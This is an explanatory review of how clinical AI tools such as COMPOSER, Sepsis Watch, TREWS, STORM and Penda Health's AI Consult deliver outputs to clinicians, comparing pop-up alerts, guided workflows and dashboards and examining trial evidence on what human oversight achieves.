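# Guided workflows and dashboards for human oversight of AI decision tools

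## What are guided workflows and dashboards, and what is oversight meant to do?

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system's outputs and stepping in when one is wrong or dangerous. People do this in hospitals, control rooms, public offices and software companies, usually using one of two kinds of screen. A guided workflow shows operators each output at a set point in the job and prompts them to respond. A dashboard gathers many outputs in one place, and operators decide when to open it, where to look and how to interpret what it shows. The type of screen affects whether anyone sees an output, how carefully they check it, and how much of the working day checking takes.

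### One score, five ways to deliver it

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill quickly, and early on it resembles many milder illnesses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a model that two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego use to detect sepsis early. The model uses each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, medicines and existing illnesses to compute the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours.

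That number is useful only once it reaches someone who can act on it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviewed prediction tools in hospital use and found five broad ways of getting predictions to such people.

The most common form is the pop-up. In San Diego, a window appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold. The window lists the main reasons for the score and offers three answers: no infection suspected, treatment already in progress, or will notify the doctor immediately. A nurse who picks the third can message the doctor from the same window. Any answer silences the alert for eight or twelve hours.

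Without the window, COMPOSER would have only a passive display. It already writes its score into a flowsheet, a running table in the patient's record, where a nurse could read it at any time. This would not interrupt her work, but nothing would prompt her to check the table either. Amusa and colleagues note that such displays can make a score less visible and less useful.

A worklist collects all patients above a risk threshold, often in ranked order. PARADE, a worklist for hospital pharmacists, re-ranks patients by their risk of harm from medicines as new data arrive. People using a worklist mostly have to decide whom to check first, rather than whether a particular patient is ill.

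The score can also bring up treatment orders directly. *Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm for early detection* describes an emergency department where an alert prompts the responsible clinician to confirm an infection and opens a standard set of sepsis orders. That alert runs on fixed rules about vital signs and organ failure, but a learned score could trigger it too. The output can also be sent to a team as a message. In some hospitals, a nurse can page the junior doctors, the pharmacist and the charge nurse from the alert so that they all meet at the bedside.

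### Three design choices

"Pop-up" and "dashboard" each describe a combination of design decisions that can be made separately. The first is who starts the interaction. In push delivery, the system presents the output unasked, while in pull delivery, the operator fetches it. The second is whether the software or the person sets the order of steps. The third is whether the operator must respond. At one extreme, the operator can ignore the output without consequence. At the other is the hard stop, an alert that blocks an action until the operator meets a stated condition.

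A pure guided workflow gives all three to the software, while a pure dashboard gives them to the operator. Most real tools split them between the two, as three clinical examples show.

| Tool | Who starts? | Who sets the order? | Is a response compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alert | The software, but only once a nurse opens the chart | Mostly the nurse; the window is a single step | No; a nurse can leave the chart without answering |
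| Sepsis Watch | A nurse opens the app; the doctor then gets a phone call | The app, through a sequence of patient lists | Yes, for the doctor, before treatment tracking begins |
| AI Consult, yellow warning | The software | The clinician | No |
| AI Consult, red warning | The software | The software, which halts the visit record | Yes; the clinician must view and acknowledge it |

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital, was planned as a dashboard for model output but became a tool for managing work after rounds of feedback from nurses. Every emergency patient starts on a triage list. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team moves each one to a "screened" or "monitoring" list, and phones the emergency doctor about every patient who has sepsis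 or is at high risk. A patient moves to the treatment list only after the doctor reviews the case and agrees. The nurse therefore looks up the model's output in the tool (pull), while the doctor receives it through the nurse's call (push).

AI Consult varies the third choice by severity. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes it as a safety net for clinics in Nairobi. A language model checks the visit record in the background whenever the clinician moves out of certain fields. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks moderate concerns, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red window marks safety-critical problems, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but doesn't have to follow the advice.

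Keeping the three choices separate guards against the common error of crediting the interface with the effects of every difference between two deployments. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, contrasts two sepsis systems. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, while Johns Hopkins's TREWS was associated with lower sepsis mortality in a trial at several hospitals. Because the systems differ in training data, exact prediction target, setting and institutional support, Mirugwe warns against naming a single cause, but suspects that involving clinicians early in TREWS explains much of the difference. The look and behavior of the alerts is one of several other possible causes.

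### What an overseer needs

A nurse who answers a sepsis alert is usually both using the AI and overseeing it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can hold at once. For example, a radiologist uses an AI tool to read scans and overrides it when it errs. The paper defines oversight as a role that an organisation has deliberately assigned, in which the person both monitors the AI and can intervene, and whose success is judged by whether harms become fewer and milder. European law requires such oversight for high-risk systems but does not specify what a person needs in order to do it well.

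The most widely used answer comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they name four conditions and argue that an overseer is effective only if all four are met.

Causal power means that the person can change the result. Formal authority to override a system doesn't guarantee this power. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the authority to override it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, reports that heavy workloads, poor training and vague guidelines hindered overrides, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade them.

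Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed 15 of the nurses and doctors who worked with Sepsis Watch. Nurses felt uneasy judging high-risk patients whose records were still nearly empty. The screen showed the risk score, but the nurses had very little to check it against, and they often waited for more data before phoning the doctor.

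The third condition is self-control, which means the overseer is fit and free to act and can stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. The fourth condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. Even small rules can weaken that intention. For example, if overseers have to file a report when they override an output but not when they accept it, they will accept some bad outputs.

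People also lose motivation when the task is hopeless. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of student tests. There were two exercises with 41 answers each, which left about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they could look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases.

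*Don't blame me (2026)* reports an experiment in which participants who oversaw a drone without any meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. People can feel powerless and still watch closely, but these feelings are relevant to any workflow where the only option is to click "acknowledge".

An interface can supply information and controls. It can't supply the authority to use them, or the time.

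### From output to outcome

Oversight prevents harm only if someone sees the output, examines it against the patient, the file or some other evidence, judges it correctly, and then acts. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring down in a similar way. The information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must also be able to act, and a workable action must exist.

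Because each link depends on the one before, the shares multiply:

P(error corrected) = P(seen) × P(examined, if seen) × P(judged correctly, if examined) × P(acted on, if judged correctly)

If each of four links holds 90% of the time, the process corrects only about 66% of errors. The formula also shows how improving one link can make the overall result worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people see 60% of outputs on a dashboard and properly examine 80% of those, or 48% of all outputs. A compulsory prompt raises the share seen to 100%, but if people then properly examine only 40% of what they see, the overall share examined falls to 40%.

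Researchers have names for parts of this chain. Coverage is the share of outputs needing review that a person sees. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs, among those reviewed, that reviewers recognise as wrong. It usually combines examining and judging, because experimenters can record a reviewer's verdict more easily than the thinking behind it.

Hospital logs have the same limitation. When a TREWS alert appears, the clinician is supposed to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians eventually evaluated 89% of them, but only 53% within an hour. The one-hour figure is more telling because delay matters in sepsis. An entered evaluation shows that somebody saw the alert and answered it, but not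 whether they looked at the patient first.

Judging alerts is hard however well the screen is designed, because most of them can be false. At the threshold San Diego chose, COMPOSER catches 80% of sepsis cases, but earlier testing put its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real case, at 20.1%. Someone who believed every alert would be wrong about four times in five. Even after judging an alert, staff may be unable to act on it. Amusa and colleagues report that case managers at Duke discussed patients whom a model had flagged as likely to be readmitted, but could intervene in only about a quarter of cases because they lacked resources and clear options.

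If the model misses a patient, no alert fires, so the error never enters the chain and there is nothing to review. One emergency doctor told Sandhu and colleagues of at least two patients who went to intensive care without any Sepsis Watch call. An early version of the app had a "snooze" that hid patients for 12 hours. The designers removed it so that the nurse could always see every patient, regardless of score.

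### Four ideas from research on automation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it leaves out, without enough checking. The European Union briefing cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings beside them. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. The doctor who stops suspecting sepsis because nobody has phoned is missing what the system left out. The bias isn't simply laziness. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to focus elsewhere when a system is nearly always right, and that people then become careless after months without a mishap. Some designers respond with cognitive forcing functions, which make people reason about a case before they accept advice on it.

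Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For example, a charge nurse sees four red cards on a board (perception), realises that three of those patients are waiting for the same overstretched laboratory (comprehension), and expects treatment to run late by evening (anticipation). A pop-up about one patient can support perception but is poorly suited to supporting comprehension or anticipation.

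Workload is how demanding a task is for the person doing it. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly they think they performed. A nurse coming off a shift full of alerts might give 60, 10, 80, 60, 75 and 30, for an average of 52.5. The original method weights the six ratings by having each person compare the categories in pairs, though many researchers skip that step and take the plain average. Either way, the score reflects how the work felt, so someone who has stopped checking the tool's output may report a low workload.

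Levels of automation describe how much the machine does before a person has a say. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-step scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. The difference between two neighbouring steps near the middle is very important for oversight. On one, the software proposes a blood test and orders it only if the doctor approves. On the next, it orders the test unless the doctor objects within a set time. If the doctor overlooks the prompt, the test is therefore ordered only in the second case. According to Faas and colleagues, the human's role must become more supervisory as the level of automation rises.

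### The basic trade-off

Guided steps secure attention by sending each output that the rules select to a named person at a known moment, and a log records whether that person responded. But they also interrupt work and show only one case at a time. An emergency doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that the Sepsis Watch calls were "completely disruptive to workflow", and even less helpful when they brought no new information. People who receive many prompts, most of them unhelpful, also learn to clear them by routine without examining the output, which is the core of alert fatigue.

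A dashboard can show patterns that are not visible in any single case, without interrupting anyone. But it helps only if someone has the time and a reason to open it, and people tend to have less of both on the busy days when errors matter most. Failing to check a dashboard also leaves less of a record than dismissing an alert.

The San Diego team ended up with both a pop-up for nurses and a dashboard for the people who maintain COMPOSER. The dashboard tracks the median value of every input, and every two weeks the maintainers check how many cases the model catches and how many of its alerts are true. A nurse with one chart open can't see that laboratory values have drifted across the department, and nobody can tell from the medians which patient needs antibiotics that night.

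## What happened when one clinical tool moved from a button to automatic prompts?

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a supervised internship and often has no specialist to ask. From February 2024, these clinicians had to click a button to get feedback from a tool called AI Consult. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checked visits and raised warnings automatically. The clinics and the record system stayed the same, so the change gives a closer look at requested and automatic feedback than a comparison of two different hospitals could.

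### The button

In version 1, the clinician clicked a button in the patient's record and chose one of four requests: a long consultation, a one-paragraph summary, a management plan or, from September 2024, a critique of the notes. The software sent the visit's data, without names, to an OpenAI model and showed the reply in a text box. Penda added the summary because clinicians found the consultation replies too long for a busy clinic, and it soon became their favourite.

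Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used the button in about 60% of visits, but they give no dates. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found in logs from February to September 2024 that clinicians used the tool in 21.7% of 258,106 visits, with use rising from 4% to 47% over that period. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, looked only at clinical consultations from July to September and found that clinicians used the tool in 46.8% of them. In September, rates ranged from about 41% at one clinic to 81% at another. The 60% figure probably reflects use late in version 1's deployment.

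Obong’o and colleagues interviewed staff and found that clinicians didn't click more often because many skipped the tool when a case looked familiar and used it when one looked complicated. This habit fails when a clinician is confidently mistaken, because they see no reason to ask for a second opinion. Obong’o and colleagues advise developers to look for alternatives to tools that run only on request.

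Clicking the button often made no difference either. For the safety study, a panel of Kenyan doctors compared the notes before and after the AI's reply in 1,469 visits where clinicians had asked for the long consultation. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. Clinicians acted on only 22% of the advice that could have made a patient safer, and on 58% of the advice that the panel considered harmful. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the most serious harmful replies and found that many endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, so the 58% may include cases where clinicians kept their own mistakes rather than followed bad advice.

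If clinicians used the button to ask for advice in 47% of visits and acted on 22% of the useful advice, then as a rough estimate, version 1 removed about one in ten of the risks that the model could have helped them remove. The true share may be somewhat higher, since clinicians seem to have asked more often about difficult cases.

### Deciding when to interrupt

Version 2 sorts its findings into green, yellow and red, and only red findings require a click. Penda's team had to make hundreds of smaller decisions to reach this design, and Korom and colleagues describe several that went wrong at first.

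Timing was one of them. Penda considered running the check only when a patient moved elsewhere in the clinic, such as to the laboratory or the pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had usually explained the next steps to the patient by then, and they found it awkward to take them back. A check that runs too early reviews unfinished work. Penda settled on the moment when a clinician leaves one of five fields in the record: chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications. The warning may then arrive after the clinician has formed a plan but before the patient has heard it.

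Even this rule caused a problem when a red warning about an earlier field appeared while the clinician was still typing in the next one. Clicking to acknowledge the warning counted as leaving the current field, so the tool checked the half-written notes there and could show another red warning. Engineers caught this loop in testing and stopped acknowledgements from triggering new checks.

Penda set the severity thresholds by including examples of red, yellow and green findings in the model's written instructions. Missing vital signs triggered a red, since a clinician can hardly choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them. At first, gaps in the patient's history did too. Those warnings were often reasonable, but acting on all of them would have meant changing how everyone at Penda took notes, so the team relaxed the threshold. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health*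 (2025) reports that the tool also flagged missing blood pressures in children at first, though Penda doesn't routinely measure them. Severity thresholds therefore depend on what a clinic is able and willing to do as well as on what is dangerous.

The first design had only red pop-ups. Testing turned up many problems that deserved a mention but didn't justify stopping a visit, so Penda added the yellow bell for them. Clinicians still have to click the bell, as they did the old button, but the bell signals that the model has found something. Version 1's users had to decide whether to ask before they knew that. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold until a yellow warning flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest, heard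 a whoosh, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Clinicians tended not to use the button for familiar cases like an apparent cold. Njeri says she finds the recommendations helpful only about half the time.

Early on, the screen showed nothing when the model had no concerns, and clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. Penda added the green tick to show that the check had finished, but a clinician could easily take it to mean that the diagnosis or treatment was correct. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of visits found errors less often when the final check was green, but they still found many. They identified a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits with a green final diagnosis check, compared with 46.2% of those with a red one. For treatment, the figures were 33.6% and 68.1%.

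A warning is wasted if it comes after the clinician has decided, so Penda chose GPT-4o, which replied faster than models with better reasoning. Responses still slowed badly when many clinicians used the tool at the same time. Testing before the launch hadn't revealed this, and Penda noticed only when its staff sat in on visits. Engineers then rebuilt the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds. Faster responses couldn't help clinicians who wrote up a visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda had to coach them to type during the visit.

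### Compulsory warnings that changed little at first

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to half its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. The study covers 57 clinicians with the warnings and 49 without. For the 49, the software ran in shadow mode, meaning the model checked each visit and logged its findings but did not show them to the clinician. Penda could therefore see which warnings these clinicians would have received and how often they fixed the problem unprompted. Version 1 did not allow this comparison because it ran only when someone clicked the button.

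Penda's managers most closely tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category came back red. When a clinician corrects the problem behind a red warning, the check runs again and usually returns yellow or green. A visit can be left in red because the clinician never saw the warning, dismissed it unread, or read it and disagreed. The rate doesn't show which of these happened, so Penda had to look into individual cases.

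At the start, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red. Over the first month, the clinicians who received warnings did only slightly better than those who received none, although they had to acknowledge every red window before going on. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so bad advice doesn't explain the result.

Faulty delivery explains some of it. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit during this period. The model had produced several red alerts that recommended oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. But red alerts weren't reliably visible yet and Penda wasn't recording acknowledgements, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In the other group, a young adult who came in with chest pain and a racing heart also died. The model had logged several red alerts, but shadow mode hid them from the clinician.

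In March, Penda began coaching its clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and training sessions went through real cases where a red warning had improved a patient's care. Each clinician also received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% in the group with warnings but stayed at 40% in the shadow group, so a change in the patients or the season can't account for the fall. But the clinicians with the highest rates slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had generally disengaged.

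Errors followed a similar pattern. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated 5,666 of the visits. The table shows the relative reduction in errors, with 95% confidence intervals, for the group with warnings.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
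| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The study's best-known results, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, therefore come from the weeks with coaching. In the first month, the effect on both could have been zero. But the intervals for the two periods overlap considerably, and the effect on investigations if anything shrank, so these figures alone don't establish that coaching made the difference. The drop in the left-in-red rate is stronger evidence that it did.

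It matters who did this work. Penda built the tool and ran the rollout. OpenAI, which sells the model inside it, paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Keeping the raters blind to the groups removes one obvious route for bias. (The advertised total of 39,849 visits probably comes from two swapped digits in the size of the group with warnings. OpenAI gives that group 20,859 visits and the paper's own tables give it 20,589, which would make the total 39,579. Nothing hangs on it.)

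A harder problem is that the physicians graded records, and AI Consult pushes clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the group with warnings and 490 in the other. If two clinicians examine a child equally well, the one who writes down more of the examination gets the better mark. This may partly explain why history-taking shows the largest gain, but it is a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions.

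The warnings also took time, with a median visit of 16.4 minutes with them and 13.0 without. The gap was widest in visits with many checks. AI Consult returned about seven and a half responses per visit, including the green ones. One clinician complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management", which naturally happens because it runs a new check each time the record grows.

### What the randomised trial found

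The study had asked patients how they felt a week later and found no significant difference. A trial designed to measure effects on patients' health began on 22 April 2025, four days after the study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report randomly assigning 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without version 2 and enrolling 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool but had no part in the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

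The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which leans towards the tool because it is below 1.

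Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss the reversal, but the trial's design suggests how it arose. They randomised clinicians, and each clinician brought along whatever patients came to their clinic. This left the two arms with very different mixtures of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are only two clinics and that one of them has much sicker patients:

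| Invented clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 2 of 250 (0.8%) |
| Sicker patients | 10 of 250 (4.0%) | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |
| Both together | 20 of 1,250 (1.6%) | 34 of 1,250 (2.7%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most patients in the AI arm came from the clinic with the higher failure rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's statistical model accounts for it by giving each clinic and clinician their own baseline failure rate, so that it mainly compares patients at the same clinic. The clinician baselines matter because a few busy clinicians with many failures could otherwise raise the average for their whole arm.

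This explanation is likely but unproven, because the trial report doesn't break failures down by clinic and arm. Of the 16 clinic estimates it does give, 14 favour the tool. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method pulls every clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The adjusted figure is the right one to use, but it still doesn't show a benefit. The interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, and a listener could easily miss that slightly more patients in the AI arm had a treatment failure. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and PATH's chief AI officer, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference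 would take about 139,000 people.

The control arm may also have been more similar to the AI arm than intended. The trial drew on the same network of clinicians as the earlier study, so the control arm probably included some who had just worked with the warnings for eleven weeks. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid triggering red warnings. The share of visits whose first check in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35%. Clinicians who kept those habits in the control arm would have made the tool look less useful.

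Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and how clinicians responded to them. They rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. The most common failure seems to have been following only part of it.

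The reviewers worked from the record and the AI's advice, without seeing the patient as the clinician had. Clinicians were right to ignore some red alerts. In the earlier study's survey, one clinician described getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything up. Still, 71.6% is very high, and details missing from the record seem unlikely to explain most of it.

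Reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI arm's records more highly. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making. But version 2 lets clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the higher ratings may come from the tool's own text. Agweyu and colleagues found no difference between the arms in specific actions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure.

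The median consultation took 11 minutes in both arms, though times overall were slightly longer with the tool. The extra three and a half minutes found in the earlier study had almost disappeared. Perhaps clinicians had become quicker at dealing with the warnings or put less effort into them, since the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The two studies may also have measured visits differently.

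### How much did automatic delivery contribute?

The evidence doesn't establish that errors fell because Penda replaced a neglected button with automatic prompts. Nobody randomly assigned clinicians to version 1 or version 2, or measured version 1's effect on errors against a control group. Version 2's instructions also included a summary of clinical guidelines and examples suited to Penda, and its findings were sorted by severity. Staff had another year of experience with AI feedback by then.

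The benefit of coaching can't be credited to the automatic prompts, because coaching worked with the button too. Penda supported version 1 with repeated training and help from colleagues, and use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months and was still rising. Individual scores and weekly feedback might have raised it a good deal further. In version 2, the left-in-red rate fell after Penda had both started coaching and fixed the slow responses and unreliable alerts, so the coaching's share of the fall is unknown.

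The strongest argument for automatic delivery is coverage. The check now runs even when clinicians don't doubt their own judgement, including in visits where version 1's users saw no need to ask for it. But it still depends on what clinicians type. In three of the twelve patient safety reports from the 2025 study, the tool could not have helped because the necessary detail was never recorded or the patient left early.

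The evidence suggests that what happens after a warning appears depends more on people than on the interface. The red window barely changed clinicians' behaviour in February, but by April, with the same window, the left-in-red rate had halved.

Shadow mode would make it fairly easy to test directly how much the automatic prompt adds by itself. Penda could run the check silently in every visit, show the results automatically to half the clinicians and on request to the other half, coach both groups the same way, and then compare their left-in-red rates.

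## What have hospitals achieved with dashboards and with guided reviews?

At Penda, the same model ran for both groups of clinicians, but only one group saw its warnings. Hospital studies can rarely isolate the effect of the interface like this, because a hospital often introduces a new model, screen, training and sometimes a new staff role together, then measures patient outcomes. Five American tools are still worth comparing because they range from a coloured dot that staff may ignore to a review that a team must carry out.

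| Tool | Who sees the output | What they must do | Evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM (Veterans Health Administration) | Clinicians who open the dashboard, and a review team | Review every patient in the top risk category | Randomised rollout at 140 medical centres | Many more reviews; fewer deaths after adjustment; no change in recorded harms |
| Sepsis Watch (Duke) | One rapid response nurse per shift | Phone the emergency doctor | Interviews and a report on the launch | Continuous use; no published outcomes in either |
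| TREWS (Johns Hopkins) | The treating clinician | Confirm, dismiss or pause the alert, on request | Non-randomised comparison of patients | 89% of alerts answered; lower sepsis mortality |
| CONCERN (two hospital groups) | Nurses and doctors on the unit | Nothing | Trial that randomised whole units | Lower risk of death; more transfers to intensive care |
| Readmission score (Duke) | Ward doctors and case managers | Discuss high-risk patients, by expectation only | Monitoring after launch | Steady readmission rate |

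The two randomised results seem to conflict. STORM's result suggests that a dashboard helps more when someone is required to act on it, but CONCERN's suggests that staff can achieve a lot with a display that doesn't require them to respond.

### A dashboard with and without a duty to review

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, built the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) for patients who take prescription opioids. A model estimates each patient's chance of an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year, using factors such as dose, mental health diagnoses and past emergencies. STORM's dashboard shows the estimate, the reasons for it, and which protective steps staff have taken, such as supplying naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose.

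In March 2018, the agency began requiring each medical centre to form a team from several specialties to review every patient the dashboard rated "very high" risk. The team had to consider the patient's risks, prescriptions and protective steps, and record the review. At first, "very high" meant roughly the top 1% of patients nationally, with a predicted risk above 16.56%. The agency then widened the category to the top 5%, or a risk above 6.09%, and randomly chose which centres would make the change first.

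This is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site starts without the change and switches to it on a randomly assigned date. All 140 centres entered the trial in April 2018 under the narrow rule. One group widened it in February 2019 and the rest in August 2019. Researchers could compare each centre with its own past and, between those two dates, compare centres that had switched with centres that hadn't. Comparing centres on the same date matters because prescribing and death rates drift for reasons unrelated to a dashboard.

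The trial counted only the 44,042 patients whose risk fell between the two thresholds. STORM already covered all of them, but review by a team became compulsory only after their centre switched. The model and the dashboard stayed the same, so of the five tools, STORM comes closest to a test of a dashboard alone against a dashboard with a compulsory step.

Staff recorded a review for 4.2% of patients under the narrow rule and 29.8% under the wide one. Patients under the wide rule also received, on average, half a protective step more, such as a naloxone kit, drug screening or a suicide safety plan. Some doctors may have looked at the dashboard without recording a formal review, so 4.2% may understate how many patients they considered. Even so, teams seldom reviewed patients using the dashboard until the agency required it.

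Even with the requirement, about 70% of patients had no recorded review within four months. The requirement was an instruction to hospitals, and the software did not block doctors from renewing a prescription before the review. Widening the category also strained staff at many centres, which then looked for quicker ways to do the reviews.

The effect on patients is less clear. The trial's main outcome was whether a patient had any of nine harms, including overdoses, falls, accidents and suicide-related events. In each group, 12.2% of patients had at least one. The raw death rates were also similar, at 6.7% under the narrow rule and 6.9% under the wide one. But after the researchers adjusted for the month, the medical centre and the patients' characteristics, the odds of death were 22% lower under the wide rule (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.94).

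As in the Nairobi trial, adjustment reverses the direction of the result. Adjusting makes sense because patients under the wide rule entered later, and control patients left the count when their centre switched, which gave some of them less time to die. But the finding depends more on a statistical model than a simple randomised comparison would. The researchers also added mortality as an exploratory outcome after the trial had begun. They chose it because the agency's records capture deaths wherever they happen, whereas patients who see more clinicians may simply have more of their falls and overdoses recorded. This difference in recording could explain why deaths fell and recorded harms didn't, though the explanation came after the results were known.

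A rough calculation suggests that the reviews alone can't account for a 22% drop in deaths. With a death rate of 6.7%, a drop that size means about 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients, but only about 26 more patients in every 100 had a recorded review. If the reviews caused the whole drop, they prevented five or six deaths per 100 extra reviews, which is hard to believe when only six or seven in every 100 patients died. A 6% drop, the low end of the confidence interval, would require only about 1.5 deaths prevented per 100 extra reviews, which is plausible.

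Other factors may explain the gap. Teams may have reviewed the sickest patients first, or held reviews that they didn't record. The label may also have had an effect by itself. When a centre switched, its dashboard began to show these patients as "very high" risk, and any doctor who saw that could act without waiting for a team. The trial can't separate the effects of the label, the duty to review, and the specialists who carried out the reviews.

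A later analysis of the trial's data found an exception. Among patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder, mortality was higher after the agency widened the mandate. One possible reason is that a team sees the new diagnosis and cuts the prescription, and the patient then leaves care or finds a more dangerous supply. Efforts to make opioid prescribing safer are known to risk leaving pain untreated and driving patients away. The result could also be due to chance, since it comes from one subgroup. If it is real, it shows that a compulsory step can ensure that someone looks at a case but not that they choose well. A mandate will also make mistakes more common among patients for whom the usual response is wrong.

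### Putting one nurse in charge of the screen

Duke pursued the same goal differently, by making one person responsible for Sepsis Watch on each shift. The rapid response nurse on duty carried a tablet with the app and handed it to the next nurse after 12 hours. Duke had earlier sent automatic warnings to frontline staff, who largely ignored them, and the designers didn't want to repeat that.

Sendak and colleagues report that the team set the model's threshold partly by how many alerts a single nurse could handle, ideally up to four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, out of about 200 emergency visits, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk. That works out to roughly ten phone calls a shift, on top of the nurse's other duties around the hospital.

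Duke made a named nurse responsible for opening the dashboard. It also measured how quickly nurses acted, with a weekly report to managers on the median time patients stayed on the triage list before a nurse moved them to another list. Nurses used the app continuously through the six-month pilot.

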